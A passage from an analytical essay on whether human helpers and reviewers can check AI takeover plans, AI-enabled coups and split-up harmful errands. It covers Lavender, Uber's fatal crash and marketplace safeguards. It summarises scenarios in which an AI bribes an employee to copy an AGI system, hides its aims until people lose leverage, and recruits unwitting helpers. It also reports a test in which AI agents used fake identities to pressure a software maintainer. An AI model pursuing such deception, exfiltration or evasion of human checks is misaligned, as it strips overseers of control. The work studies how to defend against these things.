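The rule requires a human in every loop, but most of these people only carry out the AGI's plans. They have consented to dealing with an AGI, and nobody expects them to judge what it plans. Many also realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it, so their power to refuse depends on the law not changing.

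In one story, the takeover starts with an AI that makes videos for a social network. It asks a robotics company for drones and humanoid robots to play sports for its viewers. The company doesn't know what it is helping with and supplies them at a discount as a publicity stunt. Later, a robot carrying a bag of cash visits an impressionable employee of an AGI company. He knows enough to refuse, but he copies his employer's system for the AI because he wants the money and is afraid to say no.

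| Scenario | What people do | What they know | How long the AI needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Receive a delivery and mix its contents | A cover story, or only that somebody is paying | About a week |
| Cold Takes, allies | Rent servers and buy property | In some cases, that they serve an AI | Until the AIs can defend themselves |
| Cold Takes, unwitting helpers | Manufacture robots | That they are making robots | Until there are enough robots |
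| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Build up industry | That an AI directs the work | Until robots can do it |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Carry out an AGI's instructions outside its facility | That an AGI gives the instructions | While the rule keeps robots out |

### What an AI would still need people for

All of these stories except Yudkowsky's involve a long period in which the AI needs people. People staff the power stations that supply its computers, replace failed cooling fans, run the chip factories and the factories that supply them, and mine the raw materials. Until robots can do this work, an AI that killed its helpers would soon stop running. People therefore have leverage over even a very capable AI, because they could stop working.

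The people who supply and maintain an AI's hardware can refuse to help it only if they know what their work supports. The racks in one data centre might serve a hospital, a film-streaming company and the hidden AIs in Karnofsky's scenario, and a technician who replaces a fan can't tell which customer is using the machine behind it. A copper miner knows even less, since the metal could end up in almost anything. An ordinary supply chain keeps both of them from knowing the purpose of their work, even if nobody hides it.

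Human helpers would also have to refuse together, because if one technician refuses to replace a fan, the company sends another. The miners, electricians and technicians who keep a data centre running are even more scattered than Project Maven's labellers, and most of them have never heard of each other.

Even a well-organised strike might fail, because people could come to depend on AI as much as AI depends on them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe companies that hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. People gradually lose the skills to take the work back. Eventually, switching off the systems, like shutting down a power grid, would cut off people's own livelihoods. Technicians who stopped work to disable a dangerous AI might also stop deliveries to their local supermarket. The AI could then outlast them,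 because stored software doesn't need food.

An AI could also wait until people lose their leverage over it. In the Cold Takes version, the AIs mostly behave well while people make more of them and give them larger roles in the economy. Scattered incidents occur, but they don't make the whole world stop using AI. During this period people can still refuse to help, but they have little reason to. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which rebels wait to attack until they see a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have those too and can still break out quickly.

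It is unclear how many robots an AI would need before it could do without people. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a case in which a rogue AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then rebuilds its infrastructure over a period much longer than a human lifetime. If that were possible, the AI could act before robots were able to run the whole economy. But they do not address the hard part, which is keeping the robots, servers and power supply running, with spare parts for each, for long enough to rebuild the industries that make them. Hendrycks and colleagues described humanoid robots in 2025 as rudimentary. The argument that an AI would depend on people looks strong for machines like those, and it gets weaker with each job that robots learn to do.

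### Losing leverage without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no secret plan. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A company needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, the institutions can keep running with less reason to serve people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the paper's description of the outcome, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

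Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts something they rely on. Someone who carries out a plan has little control over it even when it succeeds, because somebody else set the goal.

Critch and Tsimerman give an extreme version in their story of an extinction that nobody intends. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, and the economy improves. Robots later gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main producers and consumers. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land, so farming disappears in one region after another. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and most of them starve.

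Much of this story is easy to doubt, because governments would have to grant robots the rights of citizens and then let the food supply fail while people still had some votes. The more modest claim, that people lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work, requires neither. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI becomes a permanent loss of power only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. After handing decisions over, people may still keep the right to decide, the means to replace the systems and the institutions to change the arrangement.

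Telling executors the purpose of their work would help much less here than in the takeover stories. The person who installs solar panels on a former wheat field knows they are for generating electricity, which is a good purpose. The harm comes from the combined effect of thousands of such projects, which nobody has planned. Kulveit and colleagues' remedies, as Chin and colleagues summarise them, therefore apply to society as a whole. They include measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from having too much, and strengthening the influence people still have.

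### Cooperation that soldiers and officials could refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, police to make arrests and officials to collect taxes, and any of these people may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead, so that a small group could seize power without persuading many others to cooperate. In this scenario, people set the aim and use AI as a tool.

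Critch and Tsimerman describe how a war might unfold if nobody was in a position to refuse to attack. Governments replace soldiers with fleets of drones and program them with red lines. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack at once, where a soldier might have hesitated. That attack crosses another line. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult in practice, and stopping also makes them look weak.

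Even where people can still refuse to help, refusing by resigning can make later resistance less likely. In another story, employees of robotics companies come to trust their employers more than their governments. Those who disagree resign, which removes the people most likely to object later and leaves only those receptive to the cause. One of the companies eventually releases a biological weapon. Several Google employees also resigned over Project Maven, but thousands of others signed the petition against it.

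The argument about coups depends on people knowing what they are refusing. A soldier ordered to surround the parliament can see the target, but someone who hired the trucks a week earlier, or printed curfew notices he thought were for a film, had no such clue. Splitting up tasks could therefore weaken the check that refusal provides long before robots can replace soldiers, at least during the preparations. Hiding the purpose would be much harder on the day of the coup.

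### What could go wrong with the plan

Helpers might notice that something is wrong, as Kauffman and the TaskRabbit worker did, but their suspicions did little to hinder either requester. A helper who notices something can protect other people only by telling someone who can act on it. How likely helpers are to do this matters as much as how many refuse.

Many plans would also fail because the helper lacked the skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices on biology laboratory work. Only 5.2 percent of those who could use language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference is roughly one person, so the low success rate in both groups is more informative than the gap between them. Yudkowsky's helper is also likely to be a novice with instructions from an AI, and good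 instructions may not make up for a lack of practice.

The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better help. So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. An AI also would not have to choose a novice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin with limited expertise and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, but it came nowhere near defeating a government, and the people behind it shared a cause.

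An AI could instead hire professionals, since some laboratories carry out other people's designs for a fee. Ginkgo's robots did this for GPT-5, though under human supervision. Professionals are more likely to have the skill, but they are also better able to recognise a dangerous product. A plan like Yudkowsky's needs someone who can do the work without understanding it. Splitting the job makes such people easier to find, but each split adds a handover that could go wrong, and somebody still has to put the parts together.

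The supplier can also refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies that make DNA to order screen requests and refuse those for known pathogens. This check is valuable because the supplier has expertise that the helper lacks and sees the order before anything is made. It is weaker against the molecules in Yudkowsky's story, which nobody has made before and which might not resemble anything on a screening list.

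Suppliers can also check who the customer is, but this works best against people with something to hide. An unwitting helper has a real name and address and doesn't know he is doing anything wrong. If the supplier asks what the order is for, the helper may repeat the cover story and believe it. Hendrycks and colleagues list validating information about customers among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

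None of these checks is reliable alone, but a plan would have to get past all of them. An AI could try again after a failure, as Yudkowsky expects it would, but each failed attempt might leave evidence, such as a refused order, a payment or a puzzled helper.

### One maintainer's refusal

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported a test in which AI agents used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept their code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected it.

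The refusal shows that a person can resist this kind of pressure, even when it seems to come from several people. But a maintainer is a reviewer who can read the code and has the authority to reject it. A maintainer may also be able to reject code because it is bad or unnecessary, without working out who is asking or why. Yudkowsky's helper can't inspect what he is mixing the way a maintainer can read code, and he has authority only over his own part.

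One refusal also doesn't show how often people refuse. Suppose an AI asks ten people for dishonest help, and each independently has a 25 percent chance of agreeing, about the lowest rate Köbis and colleagues found among their human agents. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, so the AI would find at least one helper about 94 percent of the time. It might improve its odds by choosing whom to ask, like the AI in Critch and Tsimerman's story that picked an impressionable employee, but its odds would fall if someone who refused warned the others.

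A plan is much less likely to succeed if it needs the agreement of particular people. If five specific reviewers must all approve a change, and each has a 25 percent chance of agreeing, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. This assumes that the reviewers decide independently, which real reviewers would not, since one person's approval may reassure the next. Still, a refusal matters much more when the AI can't ask someone else. For example, a program may have only one maintainer, while thousands of couriers could deliver an envelope.

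## Whether people who do not know the purpose can act as a check

The maintainer who rejected the AI agents' code could read it first. Other reviewers have the authority to refuse but can't see the reasons behind the system's request for approval. Unlike the courier with the envelope, these reviewers know the purpose of their work, so their experience shows how much knowing the purpose helps without those reasons.

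### Twenty seconds per target

+972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They say the army used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets for bombing. The program learned from data about known members of the groups' armed wings, looked for similar patterns among other residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it had marked 37,000 people.

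About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. After that, the officers say, nobody had to check why the program had selected a person or look at the raw intelligence. One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, confirming only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

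Because the officers knew the purpose, they could tell that a woman was on the list by mistake. But a militant might have given his phone to his son or brother, which B. described as a common source of error, and the check would not have caught this. If 10 percent of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to an armed wing, and the check would not have removed any of the men among them.

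The true error rate may have been higher at times. B. said that when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores. A sample taken at one cut-off score is poor evidence of the program's accuracy at a lower one.

B. also said the army dropped its fuller checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

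The army rejects the officers' account. In a statement reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It denies using AI to identify militants and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. An interview with the article's author, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes an earlier army statement that acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". That statement may have been about a different system, which marks buildings.

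A directive requiring an independent examination isn't evidence that anyone carried one out, and the accounts of six anonymous officers aren't enough to establish how common the 20-second check was. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) also could not document when and where the army used such tools.

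If the officers are right, some of the missing grounds were left out by choice. Perhaps nobody could fully explain Lavender's scores, but the raw intelligence existed. In earlier wars, officers had cross-checked the evidence about each person before approving an attack. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 people would have taken about 12,000 hours, or a year's work for six people. One officer defended the short check by saying a junior militant wasn't worth the time.

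### A fifth of a second to react

The safety driver of a self-driving car that Uber was testing in March 2018 had even less time before the car hit and killed a pedestrian. The driver knew the purpose of the job, could see the road and could brake at any moment. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the crash from the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before, about as long as a person takes to react.

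The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and certainly shares the blame. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without requiring the driver to do anything, and few people can stay alert for long under those conditions. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver bore both criminal and civil liability, and Uber bore none. They see this as a human scapegoat protecting a technology company.

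An earlier warning that something was in the road, with no further detail, might have helped the driver, but a full explanation of the software's reasoning would not have helped in the last fifth of a second.

### What human oversight means for weapons

The Nation (2026) reported that during a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of its AI, Pentagon officials said unmanned weapons would always remain under human oversight. This promise does not specify what the human would know or how long they would have to decide. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, argues that people who have to keep up with machines will approve decisions in bundles or defer too much to the AI, leaving them with at best an illusion of control.

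In some cases, a reviewer could catch an error with a single outside fact. The forum post *measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to an essay by Uri Maoz, discusses a strike on a school. A preliminary US military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence that did not reflect the building's long-standing civilian use. A reviewer who saw the sports field next door in public satellite images could have questioned the target without knowing how any software had processed the intelligence. The responsible US commander confirmed that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, but this does not show that they selected the school.

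Maoz calls the debate over humans in the loop a comforting distraction. That is fair if the human has only a voice recording and 20 seconds to decide, but it goes too far if the human can look at such a photograph and cancel the strike.

Autonomous weapons leave people with even less to judge. The person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), so they act more as someone carrying out a decision than as someone reviewing it. At a UN conference in November, countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on such weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments (The News International,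 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

### The cases side by side

| People | What they knew | What they could observe | What they could stop | Who answered for harm or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse pickers and ride-hailing drivers | The general purpose, but not the grounds | Their own workstation or trip | Their own part | Drivers, for trips that lost money |
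| Project Maven labellers | At most, that a computer would learn to recognise objects | Separate images | Their own part | Google faced the protests |
| RentAHuman workers | Often only the instruction | One errand or call | Their own part | Unclear |
| Andon Labs' shop and café staff | The purpose and the owner, but rarely the grounds | Deliveries, the kitchen, the schedule | Their own part, though they could alert the owner | Andon Labs, for wasted money |
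| Ginkgo's laboratory staff | The purpose, and the stated grounds if they looked them up | Results after each run | The experiments, as a team | Ginkgo, for wasted material |
| Milgram's volunteers with the side task | A false purpose | The learner's screams | Their own part | Nobody, as the shocks were not real |
| The women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam | By their own account, a false purpose | The rehearsals and the victim | Their own part | Doan alone, for a lesser offence |
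| Officers using Lavender, by their own account | The purpose, but not the grounds | A few seconds of evidence about each person | The approval of each target | Not established |
| Uber's safety driver | The purpose, but not the grounds | The road | The car | The driver |
| The helper in Yudkowsky's story | A false purpose or none | One delivery | The whole plan, without realising it | Hypothetical |

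Someone who knows what a plan is for can judge whether it serves that purpose, even without knowing the planner's reasons. That was how the baristas in Stockholm could object to Mona's eggs. A Maven labeller who didn't know the purpose couldn't make that judgment. The correct outline of a roof is the same whether the software will help to count houses or to bomb them, so the labeller could work carefully and honestly without ever finding a reason to object.

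Knowing the purpose is not always enough, though. B. knew that the aim was to kill militants, but he could not judge from that whether a particular man was one. He also needed facts about that man and time to consider them. The baristas already had the facts they needed because they worked in the kitchen.

People who lack the grounds can therefore still be useful reviewers if they get independent information, enough time and the authority to say no. Those who don't know the purpose need somebody to tell them truthfully what the work is for. Extra time or authority would not replace that information, because a courier can't learn what a delivery is for by studying the envelope.

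The table also shows that the people who answered for harm were not always the ones with the most control. Doan and the Uber driver were each the last person to handle a plan that others had designed, and they were the ones the police could connect to a death. Zhu and Cai point out that a takeover button does not prove that the person next to it has effective control. A court that treats the button as proof may punish someone who had very little control.

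### How likely it is that somebody reports a plan

When a harmful plan needs many helpers, many people have a chance to notice it. Suppose the plan has n helpers, and each independently recognises it and reports it with probability q. The probability that nobody reports it is then (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Helpers (n) | Chance that each one reports the plan (q) | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 61% |
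| 50 | 5% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 95% |

With 50 helpers, even a small chance that each one speaks up makes a large difference. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of speaking up, all 50 would stay silent only about one time in thirteen.

A planner might respond by splitting the work among more people, so that each sees less. This lowers q but raises n. If the average number of reports, c = nq, stays fixed, the chance of silence approaches e⁻ᶜ as n grows. If 50 helpers each have a 1 percent chance of reporting the plan, c is 0.5 and the chance of silence is about 61 percent. With 500 helpers at 0.1 percent each, it is still about 61 percent. Splitting the work helps hide the plan only if q falls faster than n rises.

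It could well fall that fast. Once a task is small enough to look like an ordinary errand, a worker has nothing to notice, and q may drop almost to zero. No experiment has measured q for a real plan or how it changes as the tasks get smaller.

The assumption that helpers act independently is also wrong in practice. They often get the same cover story, and if it fools one of them, it will probably fool the rest. Suppose that half the time the cover story is perfect and nobody reports the plan, and the other half it is weak and each of 50 helpers has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. Each helper's average chance of reporting the plan is still 5 percent, but the chance that nobody reports it rises from 8 percent to about 50 percent.

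Helpers also influence each other, as Milgram's volunteers and their companions did. Contact between helpers can make a report more likely, but a planner who recruits strangers through an app can keep them apart and stop hiring anyone who asks too many questions.

Finally, somebody has to take the report seriously. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, each plan has 50 helpers, and each helper has a 5 percent chance of reporting a harmful plan and a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a harmless one. For every thousand plans, helpers would report about 49 harmless ones and usually the harmful one too, so only about one reported plan in fifty would be harmful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive too many requests for verification develop alarm fatigue and start approving things without really checking. The same could happen to the staff who handle a marketplace's complaints.

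### Telling workers who is asking, and why

The easiest remedy is to tell workers when the requester is an AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), a study of 779 task listings, reports that RentAHuman's data included agent or bot labels for some accounts by the end of May 2026. Of the listings from these accounts, 75 percent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of listings from accounts labelled as human. The sample was not random and the comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that workers could learn something about a job from the label.

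A label helps only if it is accurate and workers can see it. Even then, the effect may be small, as it was in Lanz and colleagues' experiments. A dishonest planner could also avoid the label by having a person post the job, and an AI is not necessarily a worse employer than an anonymous human.

*Measuring Proof Burden* also found that 31 percent of the listings required workers to prove their identity. Few workers could demand the same from a requester. A marketplace could reduce this imbalance by naming a responsible principal, a person or company whose identity it has verified, on every listing. Honest customers would lose some privacy. A woman who hires somebody to collect medicine, for example, may not want strangers to know her name. The marketplace could instead show workers only that it has verified a principal, and release the name if something goes wrong. That would make it easier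 to find out who was responsible for a harm, but it would not help the worker judge the job beforehand.

Stating the purpose would help more, provided that the statement is true. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment suggests that honest requesters of labelling work lose little by doing so. Requesters lose more when the purpose is private. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks that need a lot of context expose more sensitive information. Someone sending a job application, for example, may not want the courier to know what it is.

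A false statement of purpose could be worse than none because it reassures people, as the pranks before Kim Jong-nam's death may have done. Even a true statement can leave out what matters most, as happened with Project Maven. A useful rule would therefore require disclosing the facts most likely to make someone refuse, such as a military client or a named person the task will help locate. It would also need a penalty for lying, though the penalty would deter a company more than an anonymous agent with a disposable account.

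Tomašev and colleagues want interfaces to show people an agent's reputation, capabilities, permissions and degree of autonomy before they consent to deal with it. These all describe the agent, but an agent with an excellent reputation could still be working for a burglar, so the consent screen should also show what the task is for.

### Looking for tasks that belong together

A marketplace can see connections between jobs that its workers can't. Mehta and Deshkumar's rules screened individual listings for suspicious signs, but a marketplace could also compare listings that share an account, payment card, street address or web address for the results. It might then notice that jobs involving an envelope, a photograph and a telephone call all concern the same office building on the same morning.

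Most matches would be innocent. A company that is moving offices might hire a courier, a photographer and someone to ring the front desk, all in one day. The platform would have to ask the customer for an explanation or pay a person to look into the match, and both take time. It would also keep a detailed record of what its customers are doing and where, which is a privacy risk.

A determined planner could use several accounts. Tomašev and colleagues list this among the threats to markets for AI agents and call it a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities that seem unrelated. The planner could also use several sites, such as Fiverr and Upwork, which Krook mentions. To catch such a planner, platforms could share information, as banks do with some kinds of fraud, but competitors would then learn about each other's customers.

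Linking tasks is still one of the more promising remedies, because it does not depend on a worker who has almost no information. Mehta and Deshkumar did much the same by hand when they traced listings under different names to one account. But nobody has tested how many split-up plans such screening would catch, or how many innocent customers it would delay.

The people an errand affects may also notice that it is connected to others. The librarian would know that several strangers had called about the opening hours, and the receptionist might meet the courier just after seeing someone photograph the side door. Zhu and Cai argue that people who are affected by an AI agent but never chose to use it need their own ways to be notified of its actions, object to them and obtain a remedy. A marketplace could do this simply by setting up a public telephone number, which each worker would give to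 anyone who asks who sent them. The number would attract some nuisance calls, but staff could look up the errand and see whether other errands had the same destination.

### Records, and the limits of contracts

Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts and records for long chains of delegation. Suppose a user's agent A hires agent B, and B hires worker C. A can't easily watch C, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A relies on the report because a trusted third party has certified that B can check such work. If C's work causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B can try to recover the money from C.

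This gives each party a reason to check the next one. It could also make the courier pay for a plan he did not understand, since he is last in the chain and cannot pass the claim on. Tomašev and colleagues say that contracts should protect whoever accepts a task as well as whoever assigns it, for instance with compensation for cancelled work. But they also suggest that those who accept tasks put down a deposit, which they could lose in a dispute. A software company can afford this more easily than someone who collects a parcel because he needs the $35.

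Tomašev and colleagues propose checkpoints where an agent must either accept full liability or ask its principal. These would protect the courier better if one came just before an agent hires a person, because the principal would have to see the errand first unless the agent accepted liability. But a principal who receives 50 such requests a day may approve them all without reading, and one who has to read them carefully loses much of the benefit of having an agent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that strict checks add cost and delay. They fear that safety could become a luxury good, so they want mandatory minimum checks for risky kinds of task. Their framework is a proposal, and they report no trial of it.

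A permanent record that connects each task to the plan would help investigators even if nobody reads it at the time. But full records are often too long to follow, so a worker or reviewer would need something much shorter. Passi and Singh describe a researcher who used one line plot to check an agent's analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the plot's two lines did not alternate, he knew something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. For the courier, an equally short cue might be "this is one of three errands at this address today".

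Short cues do not reveal every error. In the same laboratory, an error in moving between two programming languages could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked fine. Passi and Singh therefore also recommend that organisations have the right to audit an agent's records after an incident, with an independent review.

Chiodo and colleagues claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a machine's answer and assigning responsibility for it. If a person only approves or rejects the finished answer, it is clear who made the final decision, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden. If the machine asks the person many questions along the way, the record contains more about how it reached the answer, but it is hard to tell which of the person's replies, or which of the machine's steps in between, caused a failure.

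They give good reasons to expect it but don't prove that it always holds. Investigators could sometimes rerun the program with one reply changed to see whether the outcome changes. This works less well when the new reply leads to new questions, because nobody knows how the person would have answered them.

Courts can also divide liability without knowing who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases in which workers developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so each employer's share depended on how much of the exposure it was responsible for. A court could divide damages among an agent's user, its developer and a marketplace in a similar way. But the employers controlled the workplaces where the exposure happened. A rule that counted every contribution equally would make the courier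 liable for delivering the envelope, so his share should depend on how much he could have known and prevented.

### A refusal that stops the task

A right to refuse matters little if somebody else then does the job. A marketplace could adopt what Premise did in Yemen as a rule. If a worker refuses a task and gives a safety reason, the listing would close until a person has looked at it. One courier who became suspicious could then protect the people in the office building, even if a hundred others would have delivered the envelope.

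Workers would also need protection when they refuse a task. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a large gap in authority can keep less experienced people from voicing concerns, a problem that researchers first studied in aviation and later in medicine. On a marketplace, the gap comes mostly from money and ratings. A worker who refuses after travelling across town loses the fare as well as the fee, and a bad review might lose them the next job. The platform could pay workers a small amount when they refuse in good faith and keep the refusal out of their ratings, much as the Platform Work Directive protects staff who override an automated decision.

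Some workers would refuse jobs just to collect the payment, and some would close listings out of spite or by mistake. A platform could limit the damage by paying only for travel, or by reviewing accounts that refuse unusually often. Delays would be harder to avoid. An hour's wait for a review could matter a great deal when the job is delivering medicine, though it would hardly matter for photographing a glacier.

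The evidence that people would use such a right is mixed. The human agents studied by Köbis and colleagues often refused to cheat, but they could see that they were being asked to lie. Chiodo and colleagues cite an account of oversight that also requires the person's intentions to be in line with the goals of the oversight. A worker whom the platform pays only for finished tasks has a reason to ignore warning signs. Paying for honest refusals would weaken that reason, but a worker willing to refuse would still have no basis for doing so unless the listing also stated the purpose or the platform pointed out the related errands.
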